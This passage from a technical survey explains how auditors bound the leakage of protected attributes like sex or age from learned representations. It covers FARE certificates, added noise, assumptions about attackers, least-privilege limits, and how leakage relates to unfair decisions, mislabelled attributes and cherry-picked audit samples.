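An argument that Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries*, apply to squared error gives a simpler limit on total variation. Let A be the set of cells in which the best attacker would guess "woman". This set depends on the population and not on the sample, so the sample gap between women's and men's rates of falling in A should be close to the true distance. The sample distance is the largest gap over all sets of cells, so it is at least as large as the gap for A. With n₁ women and n₀ men, the following therefore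 holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

TV ≤ sample TV + √( ½ ln(1/δ) (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

With 5,000 women, 5,000 men and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.024. This makes the limit for the three cells 0.18, tighter than FARE's 0.23.

The difference grows with the number of cells. In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters with ten applicants each, the sample distance averaged 0.25 although the clusters were independent of sex. FARE's procedure would give a certificate close to 1, which rules out almost nothing, while the simpler limit would be about 0.27. The upward bias that made the sample distance a misleading estimate does not invalidate an upper limit. But if every applicant has a different vector, the sample distance is 1 and the simpler limit also rules out nothing.

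### FARE on real records

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on about 184,000 census records from California, 1.6 million from the whole United States and 218,000 health records. The census task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute S was sex. The health task was to predict a score for other illnesses, and S was whether the patient was over 60.

Predictions from the most accurate FARE representations are at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than predictions from the original records. Stricter limits on the gap reduce accuracy further. One six-cell tree for the national data reduced the observed gap to 0.5 points, but its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 68% for always predicting the more common answer.

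For one representation of the health records, the first classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 points, and the certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. The researchers then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to make the gap as large as possible, and all 24 had gaps below the bound.

The certificates were looser when the researchers reused health representations for five other prediction tasks. The certificates for the most accurate representations with an observed gap of at most 20 points ranged from 48 to 73 points.

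### Adding noise

In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) keep the neural network and add normally distributed noise to every vector before releasing it.

The earlier population with ten billion cells shows why adding noise helps. Each cell contains only women or only men, in a random pattern. If the noise moves vectors much further than the width of a cell, a noisy vector could have come from any of a huge number of cells, about half of which contain women. The two groups' distributions of noisy vectors become nearly identical, so even an attacker who knows the original pattern can no longer use it. Patterns broader than the noise survive, but a sample can reveal them.

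To estimate what survives, the auditor centres a bell curve with the same width as the noise on each sampled person's original vector. The average of the women's curves estimates the distribution of women's noisy vectors, and likewise for men. Let R be the greatest length of any vector before the noise, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each number. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that the expected error in the estimated gap is at most

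2 e^(R²/2σ²) (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀)

With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, this is 0.09 if R equals σ and 0.42 if R is twice σ. If R is three times σ, it is about 5, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

The number of dimensions matters only through R. For the earlier vector of 3,072 numbers of typical size 1, R is about 55, so the exponential factor is about 10⁶⁶⁷ if σ is 1. Setting σ equal to R would make the noise about 55 times as large as a typical entry. Someone guessing which of two known applicants a noisy vector came from would then be wrong at least 16% of the time.

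Limiting the number of cells and adding noise both reduce the mean square contingency between X and Z, one of the f-divergences described earlier. The contingency is K − 1 for a deterministic representation with K values, and at most e^(R²/σ²) with noise. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that if it is too large, a sample can't give a good estimate of the worst gap for every population. Limiting the mutual information between X and Z would not be enough. In one of their examples, the mutual information is finite and Z determines S, yet the expected gap that any auditor measures is zero.

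The experiments compared the noise-based method with training against an adversary, a network that tries to predict S. On artificial data shaped like two rolled-up sheets, one of the adversaries measured a gap of only 0.05, but a new classifier produced a gap of 0.79. With noise, the estimate was 0.08 and the new classifier reached 0.13, so the estimate was still too low but much closer. The noise also raised the squared error in reconstructing the original data from 0.09 to 1.19. On 49,000 US census records, the noisy representations gave less accurate income predictions than the adversarial methods when the gap had to be small, and more accurate ones when it could be larger.

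Jovanović and colleagues object that the error bound holds only on average over possible samples and guarantees nothing about a particular one. They also note that finding R for a neural network is computationally hard, though a developer could impose a value by shortening any vector that exceeds it. Recipients must also be unable to average away the noise. Someone who received nine noisy copies of the same vector could average them and reduce the noise to a third of σ, so an R that equaled σ would become three times the remaining noise.

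### Assumptions about the attacker

An auditor who can't change the representation can instead bound leakage to a restricted class of attackers. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) limits what any logistic classifier can extract about S. As the exclusive-or example showed, such a guarantee may not hold after one more nonlinear step.

Diaz and colleagues seek conditions under which the failure of a limited attacker implies that every attacker would fail. Code S as −1 or 1, and let the limited attacker be a two-layer neural network with k hidden units. Let L̂ be the lowest mean squared error that such a network can reach on a sample of n people, and let L be the lowest that any attacker could reach in the population. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

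L ≥ L̂ − (2 + DC)² √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − (DC)²/k − 4DC/√k

D is the diameter of the region that contains the representations. C, the Barron constant, measures how sharply the best prediction of S varies across that region. If the groups are the same size, 1 − L is the squared maximal correlation, so a lower bound on L gives an upper bound on leakage.

This limit applies to every attacker and to anything later computed from Z. But an auditor can't calculate it without a value for C, which depends on the best prediction of S and can't be determined from the data. The theorem also assumes that both groups occupy the same bounded region and that the ratio of their densities varies smoothly. The ten-billion-cell population doesn't meet these assumptions because no cell contains both groups. Adding a little noise and cutting off extreme values would satisfy them, but the auditor would still need C.

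The auditor also has to find the network with the lowest error on the sample, L̂. If training stops at a network with a higher error, the certificate may be too optimistic. Adding hidden units eventually stops helping, because a network with 2n hidden units can memorise the sample and make L̂ zero.

Diaz and colleagues tested the bound on a representation consisting of a single number. Its distribution is normal, with mean μ in one group and −μ in the other, and is cut off at −3 and 3. In this case, C equals μ. They used 100,000 samples, 1,000 hidden units and more than 500 training runs. For μ up to 0.1, the guaranteed error was 89% to 97% of the lowest error they found. At μ = 0.1, the best attacker explains about 1% of the variance in S, while the certificate guarantees only that no attacker can explain more than about 12%.

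*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the developer choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. FRG trains a representation and then an attacker. It releases the representation only if an upper confidence limit on the attacker's gap among held-out people is below the chosen maximum. If the representation fails, FRG returns nothing and does not test another on the same data, because after repeated attempts one could eventually pass by luck.

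On three tabular datasets, FRG kept the gap below the threshold in at least 90% of runs, as guaranteed. FARE also kept the gap low, but the bounds it certified were often several times the threshold.

FRG's proof requires the best possible attacker, so its tighter figures depend on the assumption that the trained neural network used in practice does as well. In the ten-billion-cell population, that network would do no better than chance, and FRG could certify a representation that determines sex exactly. FARE's guarantee makes no assumption about the distribution.

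### Images and language models

Most of the experiments above used tables of records. Gitiaux and Rangwala also tried artificial images of 64 by 64 pixels, each represented by ten numbers. With noise, their estimated gap was 0.14, and a new classifier reached 0.20.

Work on richer data offers other kinds of guarantee. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) certifies a minimum amount of leakage from representations of brain recordings. It also proves, in a simplified model, that tightening the limits on identifying people or detecting whether they were in the training data does not limit leakage of their attributes. *Robust Privacy* (2026) certifies a single prediction. If the prediction stays the same whenever the input moves by less than a distance R, someone who sees it can't narrow a sensitive number to an interval shorter than 2R.

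The guarantee for language-model representations in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* requires independence in the population, which training on a finite sample may not achieve. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence on S is smooth, because very complex functions can fit an apparent relationship in a sample even when the variables are independent.

If leakage instead means that a model outputs a stored secret, the model's code is in principle enough to determine whether it leaks. But *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, ruling out leakage for every prompt is computationally intractable in general.

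Limits on leakage are much easier to certify for a language model's coarse outputs than for its vectors. Suppose the hiring model gives each CV a score from 1 to 10, and the total variation distance between the score distributions of 5,000 women and 5,000 men is 0.10. The simpler limit gives a population distance of at most 0.125 with 95% confidence, however complex the model is. This limit applies to an employer who receives only the score.

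A developer could also sort a model's vectors into fixed clusters and release only the cluster number. Jovanović and colleagues tried clustering on the Californian census records, with 2 to 500 clusters. Both the observed gaps and the certificates were much worse than with trees, because the clustering took no account of sex.

### Attributes that nobody has named

The sample-based certificates for representations described above cover only a named attribute that the auditor has recorded for everyone in the sample. Some researchers have hoped for representations that contain what a task requires and reveal nothing else about a person. This would apply the least-privilege principle from computer security, which gives each user only the access their job needs. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that such representations are usually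 impossible.

Let Y be the task label, such as whether a manager would call an applicant suitable. Publishing Y reveals something about other attributes, so Stadler and colleagues compare an attacker who sees Y and Z with one who sees only Y. They find the attribute for which Z improves the chance of a correct guess by the largest factor, and their measure is the logarithm of that factor, which is maximal leakage with Y already known.

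The theorem assumes that X and Y take finitely many values and that every input could have any label. Leakage beyond the task is then at least Z's usefulness for the task, which can be either I(Y;Z) or the logarithm of the factor by which Z improves the chance of guessing Y correctly.

Maximal leakage depends on which inputs are possible, not on how likely they are. Since every input could have any label, knowing the label Y rules out no inputs and leaves the maximal leakage unchanged. Y is one of the secrets that maximal leakage covers, so the leakage is at least as large as the representation's usefulness for predicting Y.

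For example, let Y be a fair coin, let X match it 90% of the time, and let Z equal X. Seeing Z raises the chance of guessing Y from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.85 bits. Now suppose each person has a secret code, which is 0 if X differs from Y and otherwise equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 9. An attacker who sees only Y guesses the code correctly 10% of the time. An attacker who also sees Z knows whether X matches Y and guesses correctly 20% of the time, a gain of 1 bit.

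The code is artificial, and the theorem does not imply that a useful representation must reveal sex or race. Stadler and colleagues therefore tested real attributes on 13,143 face photographs. They trained networks to predict each of 12 attributes, then trained attackers to infer the others from the last layer. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the network's gain on its own task. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiling helped attackers infer whether someone was white. When the researchers trained the networks to hide the attribute that had leaked most, another attribute leaked instead.

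The theorem does not apply when the input determines the label. If the task is to report whether a CV lists a driving licence, the model can output that answer and nothing more. Stadler and colleagues consider their assumption realistic for subjective or error-prone labels.

Leakage of every attribute can be limited at once, even without a sample. Stadler and colleagues show that noise can do this if it keeps the probability of any output similar for every input, a condition called local differential privacy. Limiting the number of cells also works, because a representation with K cells can multiply the chance of guessing any attribute correctly by at most K. For the six-cell census tree, that factor is six. This meaningfully restricts guesses about a genetic profile, but not about the sex of applicants when half are women, since even perfect knowledge only doubles the chance of being right.

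## What does leakage tell an auditor about unfair treatment?

Leakage means that a representation contains information about the protected attribute S. An auditor looking for discrimination also has to find out whether decisions depend on S, and whether anyone is worse off as a result.

### Encoding, use and harm

Suppose half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex are qualified. The table compares three hiring models.

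| Representation Z | Rule | I(S;Z) | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap among the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and qualification | Accept the qualified | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Sex and qualification | Accept men | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for qualified men and unqualified women, 0 for everyone else | Accept if Z is 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |

The first model ignores sex and the second uses only sex, but no measure of leakage can distinguish them because they have the same representation.

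In the third model, Z is independent of sex. By the data processing inequality, no rule that uses only Z can produce a gap in acceptance rates between the sexes. This model's rule accepts half of each sex, but it rejects every qualified woman and accepts every unqualified woman. Zero leakage therefore doesn't ensure that equally qualified people get the same decision.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a less extreme case, in which a model favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so that the two effects cancel. Ferrara's test calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a classifier to predict S from those contributions. If the classifier beats chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. But a feature's contribution usually depends on its value, so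 the classifier could also beat chance because the groups have different qualifications.

A successful probe doesn't show that a decision uses S. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) gives the same warning about medical image models, where a small neural network could predict patients' race from the representations. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) adds that deleting a whole representation from an insurer's model doesn't isolate the effect of S either, because it removes many characteristics at once.

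A more targeted test is to erase S and see what changes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used LEACE to remove the linear signal for sex, race and age from chest X-ray representations. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often diagnostic classifiers called sick patients healthy. The classifiers had therefore been using something that LEACE removed, although this could include signs of disease that vary with age.

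The erasure did not make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data, which is a separate privacy risk. On one of the two datasets, Askari and Golnari tested 72 associations between how strongly a representation encoded a patient's demographics and how exposed that patient was to this attack. All 72 were statistically equivalent to zero.

### What removing the attribute costs

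Removing S can make decisions less accurate when the outcome of interest is more common in one group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a lower limit on this cost. Let b₁ and b₀ be the shares of the two groups with a positive outcome, and e₁ and e₀ the error rates of a yes-or-no decision. If both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, then

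e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

To see why, call the shared rate r. If a group has a positive outcome in 30% of cases but receives positive decisions in 20%, at least 10% of the group's decisions must be wrong. So e₀ is at least |r − b₀| and e₁ is at least |r − b₁|. These two distances add up to |b₀ − b₁| when r lies between b₀ and b₁, and to more otherwise.

If the decision rates differ somewhat, the bound falls by the size of the gap. Since the total variation distance TV between the groups' representations caps that gap,

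e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − TV

A representation that allows perfect predictions must therefore have a TV of at least |b₀ − b₁|. Predicting the outcome well requires some leakage, even if the representation contains no other information about S.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census records from 1994, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. If decision rates are equal for men and women, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.7%, so at least one must be 9.85% or more. They trained a network to predict income while an adversary tried to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer. The table shows the results for three weights on the adversary.

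| Weight on the adversary | Gap in decisions | Sum of error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Most of the gap disappeared with a small loss of accuracy. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 hardly reduced the gap further and caused a much larger loss of accuracy. The bound accounts for only part of the errors, because the network also made mistakes without the adversary.

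The bound doesn't determine how errors are divided between groups. Overall accuracy can still be high if most of the errors fall on the smaller group. Any disagreement with the recorded outcome also counts as an error in the bound. If that outcome is a past manager's biased hiring decision, some of the disagreements may correct that bias.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared two targets for removing S. One makes Z independent of S across the whole population. The other makes Z independent of S only among people with the same outcome, so that decisions based on Z have equal error rates within each outcome. The results on census income data were:

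| Training target | Gap in decision rates | Gap in error rates given the outcome | Ranking accuracy (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Z independent of S | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Z independent of S given the outcome | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

Removing S across the population nearly eliminated the gap in decision rates but increased the gap in error rates. An auditor who cares about the gap in error rates should measure leakage among people with the same outcome. The data processing inequality also applies within that group, as long as the decision depends only on Z.

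Equalising error rates may benefit nobody. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) examined a method that equalises error rates by setting a different decision threshold for each group. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population as a whole and for the worst-served combination of race and sex.

### How the representation is organised

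According to two 2026 studies, an auditor can learn more about disparity from where information is located in a representation than from how much information it contains.

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, studied self-organising maps, which are grids of prototype records. Training repeatedly finds the prototype closest to a person's record, then moves it and its neighbours on the grid towards that record. After training, each person gets three coordinates: the closest prototype's two grid coordinates and its distance from the person's record.

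The researchers trained maps on answers to 22 ethics questions from the World Values Survey, without respondents' ages. The Spearman rank correlation between the third coordinate and age ranged from 0.52 to 0.85 across five countries. For five other ways of compressing the answers, even the best linear combination of coordinates had a correlation with age of at most 0.44. On 27,024 US census records, after the researchers deleted the columns most correlated with each withheld attribute, the third coordinate had a correlation of 0.83 with age and 0.69 with income.

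Bingham and colleagues call this structured leakage. They argue that it matters more than whether a probe can recover S, because clustering or visualising the data will separate people by age even if nobody trains a probe. For a binary S, they prove that the groups' average positions along the leaking direction differ by exactly

|r| σ / √(p(1 − p))

where r is the Pearson correlation between S and that coordinate, σ is the coordinate's standard deviation and p is one group's share of the population. With equal groups and a correlation of 0.8, the averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart.

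Therefore, *some* smooth function of the representation has a disparity at least this large. But a decision that does not depend on the leaking direction may have no disparity. The researchers equate auditing for structured leakage with auditing for fairness, which goes further than their proof supports. Older and younger Canadians may answer moral questions differently, for example, but this harms nobody until a decision depends on the difference.

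The inequality also suggests a check on the result. For Canada, the third coordinate's Pearson correlation with age was 0.75, so it explains 56% of the variance in age. If the map places people using only their answers, the best possible predictor from the answers must explain at least as much. A linear predictor using the answers' principal components explained about 17%. Bingham and colleagues don't report a nonlinear probe on the raw answers. If a strong one fell far short of 56%, an auditor would want to check whether anything else influenced the map, such as the order of the records during training. This check is more important because the map for Canada has nearly 200,000 prototypes for 4,018 people.

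The study covers only attributes with a natural order, such as age and income, so its correlations would not work for race. A low correlation also does not rule out leakage, because correlation violates the data processing inequality.

### When meaning and voice overlap

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) studies models that turn speech into representations. A speech synthesiser read 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful or whispered, producing 28,800 recordings. The voices covered two genders, three age bands and four accents. Because every voice read the same sentences in the same styles, differences between groups can't come from the words spoken.

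For each of ten models, the researchers found the eight directions in the representation that best separate the sentences and the eight that best separate the voices. Their measure of entanglement, Λ, is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. Λ ranged from 0.29 for WavLM to 0.56 for Parakeet, a speech recogniser.

Overlap matters because a probe that reads the meaning of a sentence will also pick up part of the voice. Define a probe's disparity as the difference between two groups' average scores. Shamsaie and Modarressi prove that

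average squared disparity ≥ ρ² δ² Λ / 8

where δ is the distance between the groups' average representations and ρ² is the share of the probe's squared weights that lies in the sentence directions. With δ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the typical (root-mean-square) disparity is at least 0.17 for WavLM and 0.24 for Parakeet.

The proof assumes that sentence, voice and style make separate contributions that add up, and that probes are linear. It also averages over random probes and random directions of difference between the groups, so a particular probe can have no disparity. A second result gives a minimum disparity for every probe closely aligned with the most entangled sentence direction, but only if the groups differ along the matching voice direction.

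Across the ten models, Λ had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured disparity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers measured disparity by averaging over many probes and group differences, much as the theorem does. The accent gap, which is the difference between accents in how clearly the representation separates sentences, is more informative. The published figures imply that its correlation with Λ is about 0.94.

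The amount of voice information in a representation doesn't explain the accent gaps. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how clearly the representation separates voices, Parakeet scored 0.48, the lowest of the ten, but had the largest accent gap. WavLM scored 0.84 and had the smallest. A small add-on network trained to separate the two sets of directions reduced WavLM's Λ from 0.29 to 0.08 and its accent gap from 0.041 to 0.019, while the voice score rose slightly to 0.86. On real accented speech, the difference in word error rates between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points.

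A single synthesiser produced all the voices, so some of the measured gaps may reflect how it imitates accents. The ranking of the models was similar in a check against 60 hours of real speech.

### Errors in the recorded attribute

An auditor measures leakage of the recorded attribute, R, which may differ from the true S. Suppose clerks record the wrong sex for a random 10% of applicants, and these errors depend on nothing else. Then R – S – Z is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality gives

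I(R;Z) ≤ I(S;Z)

Measured leakage therefore understates the truth, apart from sampling error. If the groups are equal in size, 90% of recorded women are women and 10% are men, and the reverse holds for recorded men. The difference between the recorded groups' distributions is then

P(z|R=1) − P(z|R=0) = (0.9 − 0.1) [P(z|S=1) − P(z|S=0)]

so total variation distance shrinks to 0.8 of its true value. For the earlier representation that matches S 82% of the time, it falls from 0.64 to 0.51, and the mutual information falls from 0.32 to 0.20 bits. A certificate that caps the gap between recorded groups at 0.20 would allow a true gap of 0.25.

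The effect is larger when one group is small. If only 10% of applicants are women, the same error rate means that half of the applicants recorded as women are men, and the measured distance shrinks to 0.49 of its true value.

Errors related to the input can instead inflate the measured information. Suppose an auditor has no record of applicants' sex and guesses it from the yes-or-no feature of the CV that matches S 90% of the time. R is then a copy of the feature, so I(R;X) is 1 bit, while the true I(S;X) is 0.531 bits. Random errors at the same 10% rate would have given 0.320 bits. An auditor who infers sex from first names faces the same problem if the model also sees the names.

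In both cases, the true values still satisfy I(R;Z) ≤ I(R;X) if the model uses only X, although label errors of these kinds can make an absolute bound wrong.

### Missing records and chosen samples

Many organisations have no record of S for some or all of the people they assess. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys fairness definitions and methods for this situation. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate datasets, considers every joint distribution consistent with them, and reports the range of values a fairness measure could take.

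Suppose a company accepts half of the applicants from a district, and separate records show that 90% of all the district's applicants belong to one ethnic group. That group's acceptance rate must be between 44% and 56%, but the rate for everyone else could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Missing records can also change which remedy an auditor recommends. In audits on US census tasks, Tomar compared several ways of reducing bias and hid S for some or all of the people during training. The recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning an audit with complete records and a new random seed changed the recommendation even more often, in 53.8% of cases, but the reruns also drew different people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Tomar kept the complete records for evaluating the models, so the result doesn't show that an auditor can measure gaps accurately without them.

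A company under audit may also choose which records to hand over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can sometimes select a sample that makes a biased model look fair and still passes statistical tests of representativeness. The paper recommends larger samples, several different tests and access to the full data.

A confidence limit on leakage assumes a random sample, so it is invalid if the company chose the sample to look good. The relative guarantee is more robust. If the model computes its representation Z from the input X alone, without random noise, Z can't reveal more about the protected attribute S than X does in any selection of people, even one the company chose.
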